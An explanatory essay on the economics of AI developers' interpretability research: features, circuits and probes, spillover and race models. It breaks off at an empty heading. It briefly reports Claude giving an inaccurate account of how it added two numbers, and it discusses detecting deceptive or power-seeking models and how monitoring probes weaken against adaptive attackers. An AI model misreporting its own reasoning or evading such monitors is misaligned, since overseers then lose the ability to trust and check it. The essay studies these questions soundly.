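# Whether AI Developers Should Answer a Rival's Interpretability Research with Their Own, and How Safety Research Spreads Between Them

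## Interpretability research and Anthropic's invitation to its competitors

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Universities, nonprofits and a few specialist firms do some of it, and the companies that train large AI models ("developers") do a good deal. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every leading developer had a team trying to find out what the company's AI was doing by September 2026.

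In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged two competitors, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability research. He added that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked the prospect should invest too. Whether a competitor should do as he asks depends largely on how the benefit is divided between the company that pays for the research and everyone else, which in turn depends on what the research consists of.

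### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote instructions for it, and another programmer can find them. A language model also runs on code, but that code only sets out how to turn text into lists of numbers, multiply and add them, and adjust billions of internal settings during training until the model predicts text well. None of the code is about state capitals or rhyme. The model acquires such abilities in training, and the only record of them is the settings, which look like noise to a human reader. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, observes that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

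Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal its method either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude, the company's model, adds 36 and 59. One computation roughly estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

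Researchers therefore look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. The model turns words into long lists of numbers, and at the end it turns numbers back into words. Anyone who has the model can inspect the lists in between, but it is hard to know what they stand for.

### Features, circuits and probes

Researchers first studied the numbers one at a time. Each number comes from a neuron, a single unit of the network. In image models, researchers found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and they could trace the connections by which the car neuron drew on the wheel neurons. Language models were harder to interpret. Amodei writes that Anthropic found some neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. This is called superposition, and it lets a model represent more concepts than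 it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A direction that matches a concept people can recognise is called a feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into features. Let $x$ be one list of activations. In the usual design the autoencoder computes from it a much longer list $f$, with one entry for the strength of each candidate feature, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up the features' directions in those strengths. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum small:

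$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so the best solutions leave nearly all of them at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method thus represents each activation as a mixture of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then examine the texts that make a given feature active and label it, often with an AI system's help. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

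A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". To test whether the model had simply memorised the answer, Anthropic replaced the "Texas" concepts inside the model with "California" concepts. The answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. In 2025 the method for tracing circuits still captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words.

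A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from activations. Its maker labels example prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and fits the classifier to the resulting activations. The simplest probe multiplies each word's activations by a fixed list of weights $w$, averages the results over the prompt and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more elaborate probes on requests to the company's model, Gemini, for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as full language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the company now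 runs probes in the public versions of Gemini. But older designs worked badly on long prompts, and the new ones did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can build a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but interpreting its output takes trained researchers.

### What Amodei asked for, and why

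The essay describes a race between interpretability and advances in AI. Amodei expected that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity not to know how they work. In the long run, he hoped for a kind of brain scan that would very likely reveal a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or fall for users' tricks. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Elsewhere in the essay he bet on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, so the 2027 goal was more ambitious than the forecast he was confident in. He offered modest evidence that the tools already helped. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, and some of the successful teams used interpretability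 productively.

Anthropic has since changed its approach. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but had moved over the previous year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour during training and use and tracing its causes. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's change does not amount to giving up its 2027 goal, because that goal concerns detection, which a team can pursue without a complete map of features and circuits. But a competitor weighing the invitation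 now would be investing in a rather different kind of research from the one Amodei described.

The invitation is only a few sentences long. Amodei writes that the effort is more likely to succeed if it "spans the whole scientific community". Google DeepMind and OpenAI already have interpretability teams, so he is asking for larger budgets when he strongly encourages them "to allocate more resources". He adds that Anthropic will try "to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value being able to explain decisions, and that competitors who do not want this should invest more as well. The tone is half teasing (the passage opens with "If it helps" and ends on an exclamation mark), but the reasoning deserves examination.

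Amodei gives two main reasons to expect that interpretability will sell. The first is that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in some uses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He names no statute, and a duty to give an applicant reasons does not obviously require tracing a network's circuits. A lender might meet the requirement with a simpler model. The second is that customers in finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm, hold back because nobody can set firm limits on how a model may err. A developer that could set such limits would open up markets that are closed to its rivals. Whether interpretability can yet set such limits is an empirical question, and Amodei cites no sales or customers as evidence.

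### Shared benefit and competitive threat

These few sentences contain two appeals. The first is that understanding AI models is hard, more people working on it will succeed sooner, and everyone will be safer if they do. This gives a competitor that cares about the outcome a reason to invest even if it earns nothing from the work. The second is a threat that Anthropic will win customers its rivals could have had, which would persuade even a company with no interest in safety.

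The two appeals also call for different research. A developer persuaded by the first would look for problems that Anthropic has neglected and publish what it found. A developer worried about lost customers would build whatever Anthropic was selling, perhaps explanations for mortgage lenders, and would have good reason to keep the details secret. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that interpretability is useful as one of several safeguards but should not be treated as the one reliable way to detect deception. On that view, a competitor could answer the first appeal just as well with some other kind of safety research.

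In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without using it up, and that others can't easily be kept from using. A published interpretability method meets both conditions, while an unpublished one meets only the first. OpenAI could use Anthropic's unpublished research without leaving less of it for Anthropic, but Anthropic can keep that research secret. Interpretability research therefore becomes a public good when a developer publishes it, and developers decide whether to publish each result separately.

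A spillover is the part of the benefit from one developer's research that others receive without paying. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $8 million to its inventor and $20 million to the inventor's competitors. The spillover is $20 million. The industry as a whole gains $18 million, but the inventor loses $2 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would not start the project. Its competitors do best by waiting for someone else to pay. Using others' research while spending less on one's own is called free-riding.

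How much a company can gain from free-riding depends on what economists call absorptive capacity, the in-house expertise needed to understand and apply research done elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues started with existing probe designs, including one that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, found where these designs failed on Gemini, and built better ones. A company without people able to do that would probably have gained little from reading Anthropic's post. Some in-house spending can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer that hopes to rely mostly on other people's results.

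The two appeals are in tension. If Anthropic shares its results fully, competitors gain the same advantage, and it can keep a unique advantage only by holding something back, which reduces the shared benefit. In practice the company has done some of both. On 29 May 2025, about a month after the essay, Anthropic released its method for finding circuits in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) so that anyone could build on it. A year later, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The company released the code, along with trained versions for several open models. By then it had already used the method on its own unreleased models, both in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and to find the training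 data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

Outsiders can copy the technique but cannot apply it to Claude, because they do not have Claude's activations. Anthropic also had the method first, and its staff have practice using it. Such an advantage can outlast publication, though it may be smaller and shorter-lived than "unique" suggests.

### Research and precautions

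"Investing in safety" can mean doing safety research or taking safety precautions. Research produces knowledge, such as a better design for a probe or the discovery that probes fitted to short prompts fail on long ones. Once that knowledge is public, any developer with enough expertise can use it. But each developer has to repeat safety precautions for its own models, such as testing a model before release, monitoring its use, or delaying a launch because a test went badly.

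The Gemini probes involve both. The formula for the probe is research, and Anthropic or OpenAI can take it from the paper. But the weights $w$ refer to directions in Gemini's activations and have no meaning in Claude, so another developer has to gather its own examples, fit its own probe, choose a threshold, run the probe on its own traffic and decide what to do when it flags something. Other methods take far more compute to repeat, even when the code is free. Anthropic reports that a natural language autoencoder needs reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and then has to generate hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe a single activation, which makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

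A developer can benefit from a competitor's research without funding it, but can hardly benefit from its precautions. Google's probes, for example, don't prevent the misuse of an OpenAI model. Competition also affects the two differently. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that it pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The argument applies most directly to precautions, which can slow a release or make each query more expensive. Developers may also underfund research, for another reason as well, since much of the benefit goes to competitors. Amodei's goal for 2027 requires spending on both research and precautions. If Anthropic publishes a method that detects most problems, a competitor could use it, but would still have to pay to run it on each new model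 and to act on the results.

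## What economic theory says about answering a rival's research

Companies left to themselves generally do too little research that would benefit the whole industry but lose them money, which is a standard problem in economics. Whether a company should do more or less of this research when a rival does more is harder to settle, because it depends on how much of the research leaks, how much expertise it takes to use what leaks, and what a company gains by being ahead.

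### Why companies do too little research

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave three reasons to expect private companies to spend less on research than would be best for society. Research is risky, and companies cannot fully insure themselves against failure, partly because such insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. The company that pays for the research captures only part of the benefit. And knowledge costs very little to pass on, so society gains most if everyone can use it free of charge, but then the inventor earns nothing.

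Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which mainly serves as an input to other research. Suppose one inventor shows through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat, which leads another to test chemically related metals. In principle the second inventor owes the first something, as does anyone who benefits from the second's discoveries, but no workable patent law could collect all these payments. The finding that language models represent concepts as directions in their activations is similar. Sparse autoencoders and probes both rely on it, and it is hard to imagine how its discoverers could have charged for it. A classifier tuned to catch cyberattack requests sent to one company's model is much easier to keep private and profit from.

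Selling knowledge is also difficult, because a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. Secrecy has drawbacks too. The company that made a discovery may not be the one best able to use it, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not governed by profit and loss would have to finance some research.

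Two recent works apply this reasoning to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that AI safety research mostly produces intangible assets such as algorithms, which leak more readily than other assets, and that exploratory research has to be paid for up front. It argues that safety research is very likely undersupplied, and proposes public grants and perhaps compulsory insurance, under which insurers or the developers themselves would fund the research jointly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a different spillover, from a company that supplies a language model to the competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit of a safer model.

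Arrow also gave a reason to think that competition stimulates invention. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and an invention would raise that to $130 million. The monopolist would gain only $30 million a year. An outsider who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry could collect up to $130 million a year in royalties, if the invention cut costs enough. The monopolist's existing profits therefore weaken its motive to invent. Arrow's comparison ignores leakage, though. When there are only a few large companies and their research leaks, competition can either increase or reduce invention.

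### When competitors would do more research together

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1984 that leakage weakens each company's incentive to do research, but also reduces how much the industry must spend on research to achieve a given improvement, because companies don't each have to make the same discovery. He pointed to joint research ventures as one way to keep the savings without losing the incentive.

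d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when such cooperation leads to more research. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research, $x$, and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost of making each item by 1 and its rival's by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover. Once both firms have done their research, firm $i$ produces

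$$q_i=\frac{M+(2-\beta)x_i+(2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

Here $M$ is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of producing an item before any research, and $b$ measures how quickly the price falls as the firms sell more. The last term gives the effect of the rival's research. It combines a loss of $x_j$, because the rival now has lower costs, with a gain of $2\beta x_j$, because the leak has lowered firm $i$'s costs as well. The two cancel when $\beta$ is one half.

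Now suppose the firms agree on how much research each will do but go on competing for customers. Each has to take into account what its research does to the other. If less than half the benefit leaks, each firm's research harms its partner, and they agree to do less than they would have done separately. If more than half leaks, research helps the partner and they agree to do more. Putting $M=10$, $b=1$ and a research cost of $2x^2$ into the formulas gives these amounts of research per firm:

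| Spillover | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.83 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 3.78 |

Even the better arrangement falls well short of the social optimum, which also counts what customers gain from lower prices. In an erratum, d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the original article's ranking of the arrangements for small spillovers. When $\beta$ is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and sales come closest to the socially best amount of research.

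According to the erratum, general research done before there is a product tends to leak more (a higher $\beta$) than specific development work. A joint programme would therefore be better suited to developing a new way of finding features than to building an explanation tool for mortgage lenders. If competitors cooperated on the mortgage tool, they might agree to spend less on it.

The model covers research that lowers the cost of a product. Some interpretability research does this, such as Google DeepMind's work on probes that need little compute. Much of it has no such direct effect, so a model in which knowledge is valuable for its own sake is also useful.

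### A model of two developers

Consider an illustrative model with invented numbers. Two developers each choose an amount of interpretability research, $x_i$ and $x_j$, at a cost of $c$ per unit. Developer $i$ can use all of its own research and a share $\beta$ of its rival's, so its usable knowledge is

$$k_i=x_i+\beta x_j$$

Its payoff is

$$a k_i-\tfrac{1}{2}k_i^2+t(k_i-k_j)-c x_i$$

The first two terms are the value of the knowledge itself, such as having fewer embarrassing failures. Its marginal value starts at $a$ and declines as knowledge accumulates. The term with $t$ is the value of being ahead of the rival, perhaps because customers prefer the developer that understands its models better. The last term is the cost.

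An extra unit of research by developer $i$ adds $a-k_i$ to the value of its knowledge. It also extends the developer's lead by $1-\beta$, since a share $\beta$ leaks to the rival. The developer should keep adding research until these gains just equal the cost $c$. Solving for $x_i$ gives its best response, the amount that pays best for any given amount of research by the rival:

$$x_i=a-c+t(1-\beta)-\beta x_j$$

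Let $a=10$, $c=8$ and $\beta=0.5$. If being ahead has no value ($t=0$), the two developers settle at 1.33 units of research each. If $t=2$, they settle at 2.0. Their combined payoff is highest at 3.11 units each, whatever the value of $t$, because one developer's gain from being ahead is the other's loss and the two cancel in the total. Rivalry therefore corrects part of the underinvestment. It also raises each developer's payoff from 7.33 to 9.5, because each benefits from the extra research the other does to get ahead. Above $t=5.33$, however, both do more research than is good for them jointly.

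The last term of the best response, $-\beta x_j$, is the most relevant to Amodei's invitation. It means that a developer does best to cut its own research by half a unit for every extra unit its rival does. At $t=2$, it should do 3 units if the rival does none, 2 if the rival does 2, and 1 if the rival does 4. Its usable knowledge is 3 in each case, because it cuts its own research by exactly as much as it gains from its rival's.

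Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, distinguished strategic substitutes from strategic complements. Two companies' research decisions are substitutes if one company's best response to more research by the other is to do less, and complements if it is to do more. In the model above they are substitutes, regardless of the value of being ahead, $t$. A larger $t$ raises a developer's best response by the same amount at every level of rival research, so the response line moves up without changing its slope.

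Anthropic's threat and its research thus have opposite effects on how much competitors should invest. If Amodei convinces them that customers will pay for interpretability, $t$ rises and they should invest more. If Anthropic then publishes a lot of research, they should invest less, at least in research of the same kind.

The slope depends on two assumptions. One is that each further step ahead or behind matters as much as the last. Suppose instead that $t=0$ and falling behind lowers a developer's payoff by $2(k_j-k_i)^2$, so a wide gap hurts far more than a narrow one. A developer should then do 1.5 units if its rival does 2, and 2 units if its rival does 4. This may be the better description if customers forgive a small lag but leave a developer that has fallen far behind.

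The other assumption is that more knowledge makes further knowledge less valuable. In the cost-cutting model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, a leak can instead make further research more valuable, because it lets a firm sell more, so each further cut in costs applies to more sales. *Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D* studies this case, in which large spillovers lead each firm to answer its rival's research with more of its own. But with the numbers in the first table and $\beta=0.8$, an extra unit of research by one firm raises the other's best choice by only 0.04 units.

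### Secrecy and openness

Developers can influence $\beta$ themselves, by publishing or by keeping quiet. In the model of two developers, complete secrecy means $\beta=0$ and complete openness means $\beta=1$. With $a=10$ and $c=8$ as before, the results are:

| | Total research, t = 0 | Knowledge of each, t = 0 | Total research, t = 2 | Knowledge of each, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (β = 0) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
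| Partial leakage (β = 0.5) | 2.67 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Openness (β = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If being ahead has no value, two developers who share their research can each learn as much as they would under secrecy with half the total research. Under secrecy, both make the same discoveries separately, and avoiding this duplication is the saving Spence describes.

With $t=2$, each developer ends up with 4 units of knowledge under secrecy and 2 under full openness, but secrecy takes four times as much research. Full openness removes the commercial motive, because no developer can get ahead by doing research that the others can use immediately. The model also doesn't determine who does the research, since any division of the 2 units between the developers is stable, even one in which a single developer does it all.

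Two developers that shared everything and agreed to do 3 units of research each would both have 6 units of knowledge, more than in any row of the table, and with less total research than secrecy requires at $t=2$. The table therefore doesn't justify secrecy. Openness can produce the most knowledge in this model, but it also produces the largest shortfall if each developer considers only its own payoff. A rule that forced developers to publish without also funding the research could leave everyone knowing less.

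### When using a rival's research takes expertise

In the model so far, a developer with no interpretability researchers would still absorb half of everything its rival found, which is implausible. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a company's research produces new information and also builds its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to learn from others' research. They showed that leakage can encourage research, although economists had long assumed that it discourages it. The more there is to learn from others, the more a company gains from being able to learn.

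A small change to the illustrative model captures this. Let usable knowledge be

$$k_i=x_i(1+\gamma x_j)$$

The rival's research now multiplies the developer's own. A developer that does no research learns nothing, however much its rival publishes. With $t=0$ the best response becomes

$$x_i=\frac{a}{1+\gamma x_j}-\frac{c}{(1+\gamma x_j)^2}$$

Setting $\gamma=0.5$ and keeping $a=10$ and $c=8$ gives:

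| Rival's research | Cost of one unit of usable knowledge | Best response | Resulting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 3.11 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 7.33 |

As the rival does more research, the developer's best response rises at first and then falls, with the turning point in this example at 1.2 units of rival research. The rival's early research makes each unit of the developer's own work yield more, which lowers the cost of usable knowledge. When that cost falls from 8 to 5.33 per unit, the developer wants more than twice the 2 units it wanted before, and it has to do more research of its own to get them. But each further unit of knowledge is worth less than the last, and units beyond the tenth are worth nothing. Once the developer has most of the knowledge it wants, more research by the rival mainly lets it reach the same point with less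 work.

If two identical developers each respond in this way, they settle at about 2.78 units of research each, compared with 2 if there were no spillover. Spillover has increased research here, as Cohen and Levinthal found it could. But at 2.78 units both developers are past the turning point, so if either did more, the other would cut back slightly. Spillovers can therefore encourage research even when a rival's extra research does not call for more of one's own.

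The need for expertise does not remove the underinvestment either. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel note that Cohen and Levinthal compared research spending with spending in a world without spillovers, and that companies can still spend less than would be best for society. In the example, the developers' combined payoff is highest if each does about 3.14 units. They fall short of that by much less than in the first model, where they did less than half of what was best for them jointly.

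Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, examined the idea in a more general setting, with any number of firms and few restrictions on how they compete or learn. They found that the need for expertise makes a firm's own research more valuable and reduces the spillover that matters in practice. In one formula they use, the research a firm can absorb is

$$y=(1-\delta)\,x^{\delta}X^{1-\delta}$$

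where $x$ is its own research, $X$ is its rivals' research, and $\delta$ measures how difficult the rivals' work is to absorb, from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). Take two equal firms with $\beta=0.8$ and $\delta=0.3$. The return on a firm's own research goes up by about 17 percent, because some of that research pays off by making the rival's work usable. The effective spillover falls from 0.8 to about 0.34.

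That is below the threshold of one half, so these firms would do less research if they cooperated. Leahy and Neary conclude that difficulty in absorbing other firms' research weakens the case for joint research ventures, and that if absorption is difficult enough, cooperation does more harm than good even when the partners share all their information. This qualifies the argument for a joint programme on general interpretability methods, because such methods may be hard to put to use even when anyone can read the paper.

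Leahy and Neary also consider knowledge from outside the industry. A firm has to do its own research to make use of what universities find. This gives it another reason to invest, so it worries less about what its rivals will learn from its work. Public funding for interpretability might therefore encourage developers' own spending as well as replace some of it.

Timing matters too, because expertise accumulates. A company that already has some can acquire more at lower cost and can better judge which new results deserve attention. A company that drops out of a fast-moving field may not notice when it becomes important, and will find it expensive to return. This is an argument for keeping at least a small team even when current results look unpromising, but not for matching a rival's budget.

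How well the second model describes interpretability depends on the method. The first model fits simple probes fairly well, since a competent engineer can build one from a published recipe. Circuit tracing takes more practice, so the second model fits it better. A developer with almost no interpretability staff would then have reason to answer Anthropic's research by hiring, while one with a large, experienced team might reasonably let Anthropic's work replace some of its own.

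### What the models leave out

Both illustrative models include only the developers' gains. If interpretability makes AI safer for everyone else, the best amount of research is higher than the developers' joint optimum. In the first model with $\beta=0.5$, if the public gains 2 for each unit of knowledge that each developer has, the best amount rises from 3.11 to 4.44 units of research per developer.

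A developer might care about this public benefit for its own sake, as Amodei's first appeal assumes. Suppose it places a value of $v$ on every unit of usable knowledge, regardless of which developer has it. Its best response in the first model becomes

$$x_i=a-c+t(1-\beta)+v(1+\beta)-\beta x_j$$

Amodei's two appeals now appear as separate terms. The commercial term, $t(1-\beta)$, shrinks as more of the research leaks, while the safety term, $v(1+\beta)$, grows because research that reaches the rival does good there too. With $v=1$ and $t=0$, complete secrecy leads to 6 units of total research and 3 units of knowledge per developer, and complete openness leads to 4 units of each. So when developers care about safety, openness produces more knowledge for less money, whereas commercially motivated rivals learned more under secrecy. But the term $-\beta x_j$ is unchanged, so even a developer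 that cares only about safety should do less of whatever its rival is already doing and publishing, and spend the money on something the rival has neglected.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for trying a different approach from the rival's. The models treat all research as interchangeable, but nobody knows yet which approaches to interpretability will work. Arrow argued that early research should include a wide variety of studies, with the less promising ones dropped as information comes in. If an approach has a 30 percent chance of success, a second team that tries an unrelated approach with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 51 percent. A second team that copies the first may add almost nothing. Arrow also thought that each decision about what to try next should draw on all the results so far, which requires information to flow freely between projects. Secrecy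 therefore leads researchers to choose worse projects as well as to duplicate each other's work.

The models also assume that interpretability research does no harm. Understanding how an AI system works may help a developer build a more capable one, and published findings may help its rivals do the same. Developers would then have a stronger commercial reason to do the research, even though it would benefit the public less. Suppose that, in the first model with $\beta=0.5$, each unit of a developer's knowledge causes the public a harm of 3 by speeding up a dangerous race. The best amount of research for society drops to 1.11 units per developer, which is less than the 1.33 they would do without any rivalry. Whether developers invest too little in interpretability thus depends partly on how much of that research actually improves safety.

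## What race models and experiments say about spending on safety

In the economic models, each developer chose how much research to do. Race models are mostly about how careful a developer will be when care slows it down and a rival may finish first. They are relevant to Amodei's invitation because a cheaper method for finding a model's problems may change how much care developers take.

### Cutting safety to win

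*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins. Its system works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A losing team's precautions do not make the winner's system any safer.

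Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all $n$ teams have chosen the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

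$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below $s-\Delta$. It has no reason to do so if winning that way is worth no more than the $(1-e)s$ it gets by losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore $\Delta/e$. With $e=1$ and a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

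Putting $\mu=2$ into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win and has little to lose by being careless. If all capabilities are known, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader when there are more teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners. At $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

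Knowledge of capabilities also tends to increase the danger, since a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capabilities or knowing everyone's. Public capabilities can still be safer than private ones if $\mu$ and $e$ are both low. The harmful information is about who is ahead, so these results are not an argument against sharing safety research. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity.

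The model also supports research that makes the same level of safety slow teams down less. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so halving the speed every team gives up for safety would have the same effect as doubling $\mu$. With two teams, $e=1$ and public capabilities, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from 67 to 42 percent. A quicker way of checking an AI model for dangerous tendencies might have such an effect if every developer had it.

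Sharing the prize is another way to make the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a commitment by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If all teams pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. The table's figure for two fully informed teams then falls from 42 to 23 percent. They also found that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous.

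### Why cheaper safety may not be enough

A developer makes many decisions about safety during a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe development. In every round they divide a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays $c$ and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works at speed $s$ (a different $s$ from the safety level above).

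Let $b=4$, $c=1$ and $s=1.5$. If both developers are safe, each gets half the market minus the cost of safety, or $2-1=1$. If only one is unsafe, it gets $1.5/2.5$, or 60 percent, of the market, worth 2.4, and the safe developer gets $1.6-1=0.6$. If both are unsafe, each gets 2.

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development earns 1.4 more than safe development, whatever the rival does. Most of that difference is the cost of safety, but removing that cost would not make safe development the better choice. If safety were free, a safe developer would get 2 against a safe rival and 1.6 against an unsafe one, and would gain 0.4 in either case by switching to unsafe development. That 0.4 comes entirely from speed. To be the better choice within a round, safety has to bring in more than 0.4 beyond its cost, perhaps from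 customers who pay extra for a product they can trust. Amodei's commercial argument for interpretability amounts to a claim that such a gain exists. Research could also shrink the speed penalty. At $s=1.2$, unsafe development's advantage when safety is free falls from 0.4 to 0.18.

Lowering the cost of safety does much more to encourage safe development when unsafe developers might be caught. Han and colleagues included a probability $p$ that others discover an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing that round while a safe rival takes the whole market. When safety costs $c=1$, safe development is the better choice against any rival once $p$ exceeds 58 percent. If safety is free, that threshold falls to 17 percent.

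Accidents change the calculation over the whole race. The developer that completes all the rounds first wins a large prize, and an unsafe one needs fewer rounds. But an always-unsafe developer has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that costs it everything. Suppose the prize is close and so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if

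$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

which is 33 percent at $s=1.5$. Han and colleagues assumed that developers tend to imitate whoever is earning more, and under that assumption safe behaviour prevails only if

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off safe and both end up unsafe. In races with more than two developers, this zone grows until it takes in even the highest accident risks.

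The cost of safety, $c$, appears in neither condition. Even the speed penalty matters less than one might hope. At $s=1.1$, developers still choose safety only if the accident risk of unsafe development is above about 70 percent, because an unsafe developer that is slightly faster wins the entire prize. The conditions also imply that some safety research could backfire. If a discovery reduced that risk from 80 to 60 percent, developers who had been choosing safety would switch to unsafe development, and accidents would go from none to frequent. Research that makes unsafe development less risky thus has a different effect from research that makes safe development faster.

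When the prize is far off, income from each round matters more and safe strategies do better. Han and colleagues found cases in which developers were too careful to maximize their average payoff, and suggested encouraging risk-taking in those cases. Their measure of welfare counts only the participants in the race, so it does not show that the public would benefit from the added risk.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

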